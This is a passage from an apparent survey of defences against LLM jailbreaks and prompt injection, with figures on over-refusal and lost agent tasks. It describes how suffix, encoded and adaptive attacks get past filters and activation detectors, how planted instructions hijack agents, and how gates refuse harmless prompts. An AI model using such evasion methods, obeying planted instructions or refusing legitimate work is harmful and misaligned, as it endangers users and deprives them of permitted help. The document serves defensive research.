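| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
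| 0.7 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Xie and colleagues' choice of 0.5 looks sensible, since higher values add many refusals but hardly any protection. Still, the model refused more than a quarter of these harmless prompts, even though its training data included 500 other prompts from the same two test sets. They say that over-refusal did not increase significantly, but they don't report how often the original models refused the same prompts. All four retrained models also scored lower than the originals on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, with Llama 3 dropping from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

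### Judging the request in words

A model may recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway, as Zhao and colleagues found by examining activations. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap by asking models whether requests were harmful. Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged all the harmful requests hidden inside nested fiction to be harmful, but resisted only 34% of them when it received them as ordinary requests.

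Their method, SAGE, needs no training. It adds instructions before each request, telling the model to look for harmful content, check whether an innocent-looking task conceals any, and then refuse or help. Across seven kinds of jailbreak, the average ASR fell from 57% to 1% on Llama 3.1, from 67% to 1% on Qwen2.5 and from 74% to 5% on Gemma 2. With an existing prompt that only reminds the model to behave responsibly, the average ASR was between 25% and 50%. Hu and Hooi also found that models often comply despite reminders, so asking for an explicit decision seems to matter. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed within 3 points of the originals, while ratings of answer quality fell slightly.

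Reasoning-to-Defend, or R2D, trains a model to keep judging as it reasons. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, had a large DeepSeek model write chains of thought about harmful and harmless requests. A guard model then helped to mark each step as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. The model in training learns to write both the reasoning and the markers, with an extra term that makes the right marker *t*⁺ more probable than its opposite *t*⁻:

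$$L_{\text{marker}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log P(t^{+}) - \log P(t^{-})\big)$$

In principle, such a model can notice that it has started a harmful response and stop. On six ordinary chat models, R2D lowered the success rate of stored suffix attacks from 28–90% to 0–5%. A perplexity filter did equally well, at 0–4%. Hand-written jailbreaks were harder to stop, and with R2D their success rate was 17% or less on five of the models but still 37% on Vicuna 7B.

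The reasoning itself may not be what provides the protection. Zhu and colleagues also cut the reasoning short in a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with R2D, which reduced its average reply from 483 words to 36. The ASR rose only from 24% to 30% for PAIR, from 3% to 5% for suffix attacks and from 6% to 8% for hand-written jailbreaks. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from the training itself rather than from the safety checks the model wrote out each time.

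*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* also finds that thinking has a limited effect on the safety decisions of current reasoning models.

 

If *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) is right about this, the large gap Chen and colleagues measured between reasoning on and off needs another explanation. Switching reasoning off changes how the model begins its reply, and that alone may make a refusal more likely. But Chen and colleagues also found that attack success on StrongREJECT fell steadily as they shortened the chain of thought, which suggests that reasoning length matters too.

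### Where the results conflict

R2D performed much worse when Chen and colleagues retrained it with the published code. Zhu and colleagues had found hardly any over-refusal on XSTest, and one model answered 4.8 points more of the safe prompts than before. In the rerun, R2D models refused between 37% and 72% of Alpaca's ordinary instructions. This is surprising because Zhu and colleagues used Alpaca for the harmless part of their training data, so these models had been trained to answer such instructions. The rerun may have contained an error, or the two teams' judges may have defined refusal differently.

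The teams' results differ even for undefended models. For what appears to be the same seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Zhu and colleagues report an ASR of 11% for hand-written jailbreaks and 63% for suffix attacks, while Chen and colleagues report 66.6% and 48.5%. Chen and colleagues count every non-refusal, while Zhu and colleagues count only answers that a guard model labels unsafe. That could explain why Chen and colleagues' figure is higher for hand-written jailbreaks, but their figure is lower for suffix attacks, so the counting rule can't be the only difference between the tests.

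The four trained defences also differ in what their designers measured.

| Method | When the model learns to refuse | What counts as a successful attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSafe | Before its chain of thought | Any answer that isn't a refusal | 7–14% of Alpaca instructions |
| DeRTa | At any point in the answer | A harmful answer, judged by hand | 64% on XSTest, or 18% after training on part of it |
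| DeepRefusal fine-tuning | At the start or after a harmful opening | Not specified | 9–31% on XSTest and OR-Bench |
| R2D | During or after its reasoning | An answer that a judge model labels unsafe | Little change on XSTest |

A ranking by ASR would therefore mean little. The over-refusal figures aren't comparable either, because Alpaca's instructions are much easier to recognise as harmless than XSTest's.

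The tests also don't show whether a model should decide early or be able to refuse at any point in its response. Chen and colleagues did not test prefilling, in which an attacker supplies the opening of the response, although it is the obvious way around a decision that the model makes at the start. Yuan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues did test it, but not on reasoning models, whose long chains of thought give them many more chances to drift into compliance. A developer could combine the two kinds of training, but the over-refusal from each might add up.

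## Tests with suffix attacks, fixed and fitted to the module

Researchers report three tests under the name "suffix attack". Some researchers use stored suffixes made for another model. Others optimise new suffixes against the model without its refusal-first module, and a few optimise them against the model and the module together. A module can look almost perfect in the easier tests and still fail against an attacker who knows it is there.

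### What each test can show

Stored suffixes are popular because making new ones takes a lot of computation. GCG, the standard optimiser, makes about 256,000 queries to the model for one 20-token suffix, by the figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The tests of PreSafe used stored suffixes. A low ASR in such a test shows that the system resists attacks anyone can copy from a public collection. It doesn't show that the module stopped them, because suffixes made for another model might have failed on this one anyway. It also doesn't show how the module would handle new suffixes, especially if its designers trained it on the same collection.

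Suffixes optimised against the undefended model are a harder test, because researchers can first confirm that they work. If the ASR is 60% without the module and 2% with it, the module is stopping attacks that would otherwise succeed. But the optimisation didn't account for the module, so the suffixes may be easy to detect in ways that a slightly different search would have avoided. For a retrained model, the equivalent test uses suffixes optimised against the original weights.

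When researchers optimise a suffix against the model and the module together, it has to get past the module and produce a harmful answer. This is a harder test, as Bosco and Srinivasan found when they fitted suffixes to their complete gate on a transformer. A low ASR shows that one attack failed within one budget, and a better attack or a bigger budget might still succeed. The attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to the module's strength. For example, an optimiser that relies on gradients can't optimise through a controller's fixed rules, but an attacker might get past them by trial and error.

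### Why perplexity filters catch stored suffixes

A perplexity filter, like the one that Chen and colleagues compared with PreSafe, rejects a prompt if this measure of surprise passes a threshold:

$$\log \text{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here *x_i* is the token at position *i* and *n* is the number of tokens. An optimiser like GCG chooses tokens for their effect on the answer rather than for their meaning. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) reports that the resulting prompts have far higher perplexity than ordinary ones.

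The formula averages over the whole prompt, so a long request can hide a short suffix. If 180 ordinary tokens have an average surprise of 3 and 20 suffix tokens have an average of 10, the whole prompt scores only 3.7. A windowed filter scores short stretches of the prompt separately, so it would find the stretch that scores 10.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested the plain and windowed filters, including against suffixes optimised for low perplexity as well as for a harmful answer. These suffixes almost always got past the plain filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one. Putting more emphasis on low perplexity made the attack stop working. This is a respectable result for such a simple defence, but it depends on GCG's difficulty in finding suffixes that are both readable and effective.

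Other attacks don't have this difficulty. A role-play scenario or a request reworded by a language model is fluent from the start, so its perplexity is ordinary. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between stored suffixes and hand-written jailbreaks.

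A low attack success rate on stored suffixes may mean only that a module has learned to recognise gibberish. A simple check is to run a perplexity filter on the same suffixes. If the filter does nearly as well as the module, the test gives little reason to expect the module to stop fluent attacks.

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* argues, more hopefully, that if a model can learn to write working suffixes, they must follow some pattern that another model could learn to spot. This is plausible for the suffixes that such a model already writes, but less convincing once an attacker can query the detector and look for suffixes that don't fit the pattern.

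Perplexity filters also reject harmless text, and in the 2023 tests they flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions on average. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a programmer who pastes in an error log and asks how to kill the process might get a refusal because of the log.

### JBShield and its replacement

Gates that read activations can test for concepts rather than strange text. *JBShield* (2025) presented one that scores each prompt for two concepts, "toxic" and "jailbreak", and treats the prompt as an attack only if both scores pass their thresholds. When it detects an attack, it strengthens the toxic concept in the model's activations and weakens the jailbreak one, so that the model itself refuses.

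JBShield's designers ran adaptive tests using three kinds of attack, with 50 prompts for each model, and reported "exceptional robustness". The suffix attack never succeeded on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built a stronger adaptive attack for the same model and found that it often got past the defence.

An attack that a paper calls "adaptive" may still be weak. Derya and Sunar note that the JBShield paper doesn't describe its adaptive suffix attack in detail, and they found no public code for it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the attack failed because JBShield was strong or because the attack was weak.

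Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). JBShield reads one layer for each concept, and a prompt escapes if either score is low. RTV combines readings from several places into one score. It takes the activations of the last five tokens at three of the model's 32 layers and measures how closely each one aligns with the refusal direction for that layer. The resulting 15 numbers form the prompt's "fingerprint", *f*. RTV compares the fingerprint with those of ordinary harmless prompts and plainly harmful ones:

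$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}, \qquad M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\; d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big)$$

For each group *c*, *μ_c* is the average fingerprint, and *Σ_c* describes how the 15 numbers vary, individually and together. The distance *d_c* is large when a fingerprint is unusual for that group. RTV flags a prompt if *M* exceeds a threshold, which means the prompt resembles neither group.

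RTV therefore lets plainly harmful requests through on purpose. If the burglar asks directly how to break into a house, his prompt resembles other harmful prompts, and RTV leaves the refusal to the model. RTV detects only disguised requests, so it adds no protection to a model that answers plain harmful ones.

Derya and Sunar calibrated RTV on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, without any jailbreaks. At a target false alarm rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 suffix prompts that they had fitted to JBShield. At a target of 1%, it caught 81% of them. They describe the 164 as all the prompts from their attack, but the counts in their main results add up to 463, and they don't explain the difference.

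The 5% is also an average over two groups. RTV flagged 7 of 100 harmless instructions and 3 of 100 plainly harmful ones. For honest users, the relevant rate is the 7% on harmless instructions. Those instructions came from Alpaca, and Derya and Sunar didn't test harmless prompts that sound alarming.

Against older attacks, RTV was often less sensitive than JBShield's detector. The table shows the share of 50 prompts that each one caught.

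| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 91% | 96% |
| Ordinary GCG suffixes | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN, an automated search for readable jailbreaks | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |

RTV caught every prompt from five other attacks. The comparison favours JBShield, which needs 30 examples of each kind of attack and assumes the defender knows which kind to expect. Still, the results for AutoDAN and PAIR suggest that RTV, like the perplexity filter, has trouble with fluent text.

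RTV also did better on suffixes fitted to JBShield (100%) than on ordinary ones (88%). Those suffixes were an adaptive attack when Derya and Sunar used them against JBShield, but a fixed one against RTV. An adaptive result therefore applies only to the module the suffixes were fitted to.

### How well RTV withstood a fitted attack

Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its fingerprint, calibration and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 harmful requests, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 14%. That attack used 13 times as many iterations per request as their attack on JBShield.

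The 13-fold figure combines failed and successful attacks. Attacks on most requests failed after using nearly the whole budget of 600 iterations, while the successful ones took 181 on average. An attacker who needs one particular answer will usually fail within this budget. If any of the 100 answers would do, the attacker would need about 7,350 iterations per success, including those used in failed attacks.

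Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's goals. They say the attacker must move the activations one way along the refusal direction to stop the model from refusing, but the opposite way to make the prompt resemble a harmless one. This seems doubtful, because models don't normally refuse harmless prompts either, so moving a request away from refusal should make it look more harmless, at least along that direction. The attack may instead be difficult because it has to match all 15 numbers at once.

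It is harder to predict whether another attack would fail if nobody knows quite why this one did. RTV's designers tested their own defence only on Llama 3 8B, and JBShield's designers had also tested their own. RTV's designers acknowledge that earlier researchers got past similar detectors that use raw activations. Those researchers could directly change the numbers the model takes as input, which requires more access than adding text. RTV's resistance to such attacks is unknown.

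Like other gates on activations, RTV takes little compute to run but needs new settings for each model. With 20 or more calibration prompts in each group, it caught at least 97% of the suffixes fitted to JBShield, but with only ten it caught 79%.

### Twelve published defences

Other defences have shown the same pattern as JBShield. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

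This is strong evidence that the usual tests are too easy, but it doesn't give a failure rate for refusal-first modules. Four of the twelve defences were separate detectors, the closest to such modules, and Nasr and colleagues tested those four against prompt injections. The others included special prompts and retrained models, and none was a gate on activations. The team also chose the defences to cover a range of techniques and tested them on different benchmarks, so the results can't be used to rank them.

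Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why the original results were so misleading. First, small fixed test sets make it easy to fit a defence to known attacks, and real attackers will try something else. Second, generic optimisers such as GCG do produce new attacks, but researchers often run them with small budgets and without adjusting them to the defence. The team concludes that a test can never prove a defence robust. The best available evidence is a determined attack that fails, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the attack was.

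The automated attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which a service doesn't have to reveal. But hiding the scores probably only slows an attacker down, because a refusal still reveals that the detector fired.

### The theoretical limit on prompt filters

If every tested filter has holes, a better one might still exist. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no filter much faster than the model can protect every possible model. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The classic puzzle asks for

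$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

where *p* and *q* are large primes. Someone who knows *p* and *q* can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as we know, has to start with *r* and square it *t* times, keeping the remainder after division by *n* each time. More computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

The proof hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, and the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes ordinary prompts uses random numbers to choose its words. A puzzle that looks random can replace these numbers, and the prompt will still look ordinary. A model with enough time can recover the puzzle from the words, solve it and read the request.

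In the formal version, *M* is any language model that spends time of order *t* on each token, and *G* is any source of harmless prompts with enough variety. The theorem states that there is a modified model *M′* and an adversarial source *G′* with three properties:

1. When *M′* receives a prompt from *G′*, it answers the hidden harmful request almost exactly as *M* would answer the open one.
2. On nearly all prompts from *G*, *M′* behaves exactly like *M*.
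3. No filter whose running time grows more slowly than *t^ε*, for some fixed *ε* between 0 and 1, can do much better than guessing whether a prompt came from *G* or *G′*.

The third property rests on the unproven assumption that the squaring has no shortcut. The newer version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), assumes more generally that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and here it helps make the puzzle look random. Cryptographers widely accept assumptions of this kind. A large quantum computer would break the classic puzzle but might not break some others.

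The theorem requires the filter to be weaker than the model, because a filter with as much time could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic. Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models, and a guard as large as the model would be slow and expensive and would need its own safeguard. Other versions of the theorem in the 2025 paper cover stronger filters, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker by using a secret key.

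### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies most directly to a separate controller. It doesn't cover a model trained to refuse or a gate on activations, although such a gate might still miss a request that the model unlocks only after the gate has scored the prompt.

Even for separate controllers, the theorem implies little about everyday attacks. It shows that some model exists for which filtering fails, and that model has a special mode for solving puzzles and obeying what they contain. The 2025 paper acknowledges that such a model "may exhibit contrived behavior". The theorem doesn't show that any commercial model has this mode, and it gives no ASR for suffixes, role-play or anything else. It also gives no value for *ε*, so nobody can use it to tell whether a particular guard is too small. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*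 (2025), is therefore broader than the result, which rules out a filter that works for every model.

Ball and colleagues argue that real models come close enough to this case for it to matter, since they can decode simple codes that a guard may not. In their experiment, Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts in plain text, and between 66% and 88% after the researchers encoded them. ShieldGemma already let through 79% in plain text, so encoding made less difference, with 78% to 92% of the encoded prompts getting through. Quanta Magazine describes work by Fairoze and colleagues in which encoded requests got past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

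These results show a real weakness in some filters, which miss requests that the model can read. But the encoded prompts look strange, unlike those in the proof, so an operator could block most of them by refusing anything that appears to be encoded, though this would also turn away some honest users. No fast filter can stop the prompts in the proof because they look ordinary. Ball and colleagues measured only how many encoded prompts got past the two guards, and they illustrated the effect on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with just two examples.

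### Why an imperfect gate may still be worth having

Defenders can accept all of this and still argue that an imperfect gate is useful, because some attackers will give up if attacks become slower and less reliable. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling detectors a "useful—but limited" component because they block unsophisticated attacks. Their experiments don't test whether slower, less reliable attacks deter attackers. The researchers assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all.

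RTV's 13-fold increase in iterations is some evidence for the argument, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how long each iteration takes. If a successful attack takes minutes on a rented processor, an attack that takes 13 times as long is still practical. The argument is also stronger for attacks that need fresh effort for every request. Once somebody publishes a suffix that works on many requests, others can copy it without repeating the search. An operator can respond by training the gate on published suffixes, and a test with stored suffixes is the right way to evaluate that defense.

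The gate can also work alongside later checks. If a gate misses 10% of attacks and a check on the answer misses 10% of those, only 1% get through. This assumes their mistakes are unrelated, but an attacker who knows about both will look for prompts that defeat both. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded against several detectors combined. Each extra check also adds false alarms, as Luo and Han found with their stack of defences.

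A check on the answer uses different evidence, and an answer is harder to disguise than a question. Ball and colleagues prove a limit for output filters too, even those that run longer than the model. But the limit concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

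## Tests with injected instructions

Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a language model that can operate tools such as email and online banking, to pay the bill in a file. While doing this, the agent reads an instruction, planted by an attacker, to send money to the attacker's account. The agent should ignore that instruction and pay the bill, because the user's request is legitimate. If a refusal-first module refuses the whole task, it stops the attack but leaves the bill unpaid.

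Indirect prompt injection is therefore a different problem from a harmful request. An honest user loses nothing when a model refuses to explain burglary, but when an agent refuses a task because of planted instructions, all the harm falls on the honest user. If any suspicious text stops the agent, an attacker can also disrupt a company's work just by planting some. So a module's record against prefix injection is a poor guide to how well it handles planted instructions.

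### How agent benchmarks keep score

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that many later tests use. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own tools, stored data, user tasks and planted goals, such as sending money to the attacker or forwarding a security code. Pairing each of the 97 user tasks with every planted goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. A program scores each case, mainly by inspecting the simulated accounts and files. The team avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction might fool it too.

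The benchmark produces three figures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
- **Targeted ASR** is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the planted goal.

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of the user tasks without an attack and 50% under attack, and the targeted ASR was 48%. A low ASR can be misleading without the other two figures, because weak agents often fail at the attacker's task as well. Cohere's Command R+ carried out the attacker's task in only 1% of cases, but it completed only 25% of the user tasks without an attack.

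### What it costs to refuse the task

In an invented example, an agent gets 100 tasks, each involving a document with a planted instruction. Without a gate, the agent obeys the attacker in 40 tasks, completes the user's task in 50 and does neither in the other 10. The operator then adds a gate that refuses any task whose document it flags, and it flags 90 of the 100. In the remaining 10 tasks, the agent obeys the attacker in two and completes the user's task in five.

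| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted ASR | 40% | 2% |
| Utility under attack | 50% | 5% |

The gate reduced ASR by 95% in relative terms, but it also cut completed tasks by 90%. It prevented 38 successful attacks and stopped 45 tasks that the agent would have completed safely.

How much this matters depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of a service's 100,000 tasks involve a planted instruction, losing 45 of them is a minor problem. If the gate also wrongly stopped 3% of the ordinary tasks, it would block about 3,000 more, and those errors would matter far more than its behaviour under attack.

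The AgentDojo team tested a gate of this kind on GPT-4o. The gate checked every tool output with a detector from the security company ProtectAI and aborted the task if the detector flagged anything. Utility under attack fell from 50.0% to 21.1%. The paper's introduction reports an attack success rate of 8% with a detector, although another success rate in the introduction doesn't match the results tables.

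### Detectors on ordinary tool outputs

The ProtectAI detector stops many tasks that involve no attack. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured this for fifteen detectors. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. These outputs contained no injected instructions, so every flag was a false alarm. Liu then planted instructions, repeated the calls, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the output from the first run.

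Liu did the same with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and also used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The table shows five of the detectors. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags at least one of the task's harmless outputs at the default threshold. For the last three columns, Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

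| Detector | AgentDojo tasks blocked without an attack | Injections caught: AgentDojo | Injections caught: τ-bench | Injections caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

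PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a bank's routine message confirming a new password. At the default threshold, a gate built on PIGuard would have stopped the user's task.

Even a 1% false positive rate adds up, because an agent reads many outputs during one task. If the detector flags a share *f* of harmless outputs, and its mistakes are independent, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm among *k* outputs is

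$$B = 1-(1-f)^k$$

The AgentDojo tasks have about 3.5 outputs each. With the false positive rate *f* at 30.1%, which Liu measured for ProtectAI's detector, the formula gives 71%, close to the measured 69.1%. With *f* at 1%, it gives 3.5% for these tasks and 18% for a task with 20 outputs.

Results on one benchmark are a poor predictor of results on another. The rank correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA texts, though none of the attacks that Liu used in the test. The training data also included 53 of the 62 planted instructions in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs containing those instructions and 55.8% of outputs containing one of the other nine. The comparison is rough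 because nine is a small number, but familiar wording doesn't seem to have helped in an unfamiliar kind of text. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on text that resembled tool outputs.

Planted instructions that ask for something harmless are particularly hard to detect. On BIPIA's examples of unrelated, harmless tasks, PIGuard caught 93%, while no other approach caught more than 39%. AlignTree had similar trouble with commands that don't look harmful. Liu also tried two general language models as judges and told them what the user had asked for. These judges caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best detectors.

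### When the attacker adapts

Liu used only fixed attacks and therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that had up to six rounds per planted goal. The attacker was told only whether its attempts had succeeded and had no access to the model's weights. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o-mini for three filters that screen or clean tool outputs, and for DRIFT, which mainly restricts what the agent may do.

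| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without any defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although it appeared perfect against the fixed attack. When there was no attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the number of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

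A defence can also look effective because of the model it is tested on. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence would have had a near-zero ASR.

The attack's success also depends on the user's request. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. In such a task, the agent is supposed to act on what it reads, so the attacker's text can look like ordinary data and be hard to detect.

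### Results from the developers of current models

The newest commercial models resist planted instructions much better than GPT-4o did. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect ones. The next model failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

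These are averages over single attempts, and a real attacker can keep trying. On a set of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), are 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. Anthropic gives 20.0% for Sol, not 27.0%, so the two companies' tests must have differed, and Astra's 8.5% shouldn't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%.

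The ASR also depends on what the agent is operating. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and still 57.1% of the time with them.

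Safeguards helped more in web browsers. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% in another browser test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could still be about 2%.

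The developers ran, commissioned or took part in the tests behind these figures. OpenAI's section on prompt injection gives no figure for utility under attack, so readers can't tell how often Astra finished the user's task after resisting the planted instruction.

### Ranking instructions by their source

A developer can train a model to rank instructions by their source, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from a web page has no authority. The model can then treat a planted instruction as information and carry on with the task. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in tests of this "instruction hierarchy" where users try to override the developer. The 99.79% for indirect attacks is the relevant figure for planted instructions. Because the model learns the ranking in training, it isn't guaranteed to follow it.

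Simpler methods use the prompt to remind the model of the ranking. When Debenedetti and colleagues put special markers around tool outputs and told GPT-4o to ignore any instructions inside them, utility under attack rose from 50.0% to 55.6%. Repeating the user's request after every tool call raised it to 67.3%. Unlike the detector, both methods improved utility under attack, though Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that repetition would withstand an adaptive attack.

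### CaMeL: separating data from instructions

CaMeL is a system that tries to make planted instructions impossible to obey, so that it doesn't have to recognise them. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't use tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call. Microsoft's FIDES also controls the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

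In the bill example, the plan exists before either model reads the file, so a planted instruction can't add a second payment. The policy can also forbid payments to an account number that comes from an untrusted source. But the correct account number is also in the file, so the operator has to trust the file, ask the user to confirm the number, or block the payment.

Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective of their ten defences overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced utility the most when there was no attack. This may be partly because some tasks are hard to plan in advance. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the agent can't know which tools it will need until it reads the list. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable" to that of an undefended agent.

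The guarantee also has limits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. Separating the plan from the data also doesn't ensure that the data is trustworthy. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with a planted instruction to recommend that hotel, which could lead the agent to give the user bad advice even if it follows its plan exactly.

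### Limiting what the tools can do

Restricting an agent's tools can limit the damage with less loss of utility than aborting the task. In AgentDojo's version, GPT-4o chose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, and the system withheld the rest. An agent that only has to summarise emails then can't send any. This lowered the ASR to 7.5%, about the same as with the detector, but utility under attack was 56.3%, compared with 21.1% for the detector. The DeepRefusal preprint offers weaker evidence for restricting tools. Injections succeeded far more often without its gateway, but the gateway does more than restrict tool calls.

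More elaborate permission systems also did fairly well against the adaptive attacker. Progent, which sets rules for individual tool calls, had an ASR of 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini. ROPE checks whether sensitive details such as a payee came from the user. Each system reduced utility by at most 7 percentage points when there was no attack. Ma and some of the same colleagues designed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

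Permissions don't stop an attack that needs only the tools the user's task requires. This was true of 17% of AgentDojo's test cases. An agent allowed to send emails can leak private data in an email that looks normal, and one that pays bills can pay the wrong person.

### Where a gate still helps

A gate can help in these cases if it evaluates a single action instead of the whole task. The agent could read and draft freely, and the gate would run only before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, a deletion or an email to an outsider. After a false alarm, the user would usually have to answer just one question, without losing the work already done. The gate would also have better evidence than a detector that receives only a document, because it could compare the proposed action with the user's request.

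OpenAI tested a related safeguard, a policy that tells the model when to ask the user for approval. The test simulated a workplace with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but no planted instructions. The policy lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its rate of data leaks hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

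Asking for approval works only if the user can spot what is wrong. A user who asked the agent to pay a bill expects a payment request and may not check the account number. The gate would be more useful if it also showed where the number came from and flagged that the user had never paid that account.

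## Gates in deployed systems and under human testing

Some companies now run gates in front of their commercial models, mainly to withhold help with weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its gates, including thousands of hours of attacks by outside testers. Few testers got through, but the first system they attacked also refused almost half of ordinary traffic.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

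Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used two classifiers to screen the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's Claude. The input classifier is a refusal-first module that reads the prompt, and the output classifier is a streaming monitor that scores the answer at every token. Both are language models that the team retrained for this one task.

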